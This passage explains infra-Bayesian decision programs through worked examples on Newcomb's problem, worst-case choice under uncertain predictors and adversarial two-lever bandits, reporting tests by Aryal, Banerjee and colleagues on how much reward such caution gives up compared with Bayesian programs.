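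Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a small program of this kind on Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10 and 1 instead of a million and a thousand. The program took one box if the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes if it was below. The evidential formula gives the same threshold, because 10α = 11(1 − α) + α when the accuracy α is 0.55. The program had the prizes and the accuracy in advance, so it did not need the worst-case rule. It took one box because Aryal and colleagues let the prediction depend on its policy.

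An offer raises the same difficulty as a threat if the program doesn't know which choice the predictor rewards, and the worst-case rule would then matter. Suppose a perfect predictor follows either Nozick's rule or the opposite rule, with the original prizes, and the chance of Nozick's rule is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst expected value is $400,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both, so under the worst-case rule the program should take both. If the range is 0.45 to 0.6, the worst value for one box rises to $450,000, and the program should take only one.

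*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts on LessWrong, treats problems like Newcomb's as situations an agent faces repeatedly. Unlike someone who meets a powerful stranger only once, the agent therefore has a chance to learn how the predictor behaves.

Experience may not help even then. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the program repeatedly chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change before every round, and an adversary might be setting them. The program always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would not have switched even if the first had paid more for a long time, because an adversary could have been making that lever look attractive. A mugger who lets people off lightly for small payments could be setting a similar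 trap.

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward this caution gives up. One lever gave a reward more often than the other, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian program that began almost certain that its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian program. A Bayesian program that began with the right probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian program still avoided the better lever. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian program that had the right probability and pulled whichever lever looked best.
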